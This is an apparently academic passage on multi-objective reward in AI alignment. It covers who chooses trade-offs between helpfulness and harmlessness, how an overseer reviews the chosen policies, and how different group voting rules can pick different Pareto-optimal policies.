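*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that scalar reward can encode only goals in which everything is comparable and commensurable. Whether this is a defect depends on the stage of the decision. People may have no settled view on how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth, and a reward vector can record that. But the model still has to return a response, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with vector rewards needs a way to choose between those vectors.

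### Who chooses the trade-off

The developer usually chooses among non-dominated policies by setting weights, floors or limits. Vamplew and colleagues object that engineers are seldom ethicists or lawyers, and may not bear responsibility for what a system does after release. They propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies for different priorities, an overseer or the system itself selects one, and the overseer reviews the results. If the outcome was undesirable but accurately predicted, the overseer can select another policy without retraining. If the predictions were inaccurate, the system needs more training. A newly discovered objective may require changes to the system.

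A non-dominated policy will still face some unforeseen trade-offs. For example, a parrot might get loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should ask a person or shut down safely if it can. If there is no time for either, it has to act and report the decision for review.

Another option is to let each stakeholder pick a policy from the trained set, as Adikari and colleagues do, instead of looking for a compromise. This works well for matters of taste such as length, where each user's choice affects only them. It works less well for harmlessness, because a user who asks for hazardous instructions could set its weight to zero and put other people at risk. A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum level of harmlessness and letting users choose among the policies that meet it.

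When everyone has to share one policy, the group needs a rule to choose it, and reasonable rules can give completely different results. Suppose 60% of users weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, while the other 40% weight them at 0.1 and 0.9. The model mixes the hazardous answer A and the refusal B.

| Group rule | Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
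| Majority vote | Always A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Highest average utility | Always B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Highest utility for the worse-off group | A or B, equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, both on the two rewards and on the utilities of the two groups, so dominance can't settle the disagreement.
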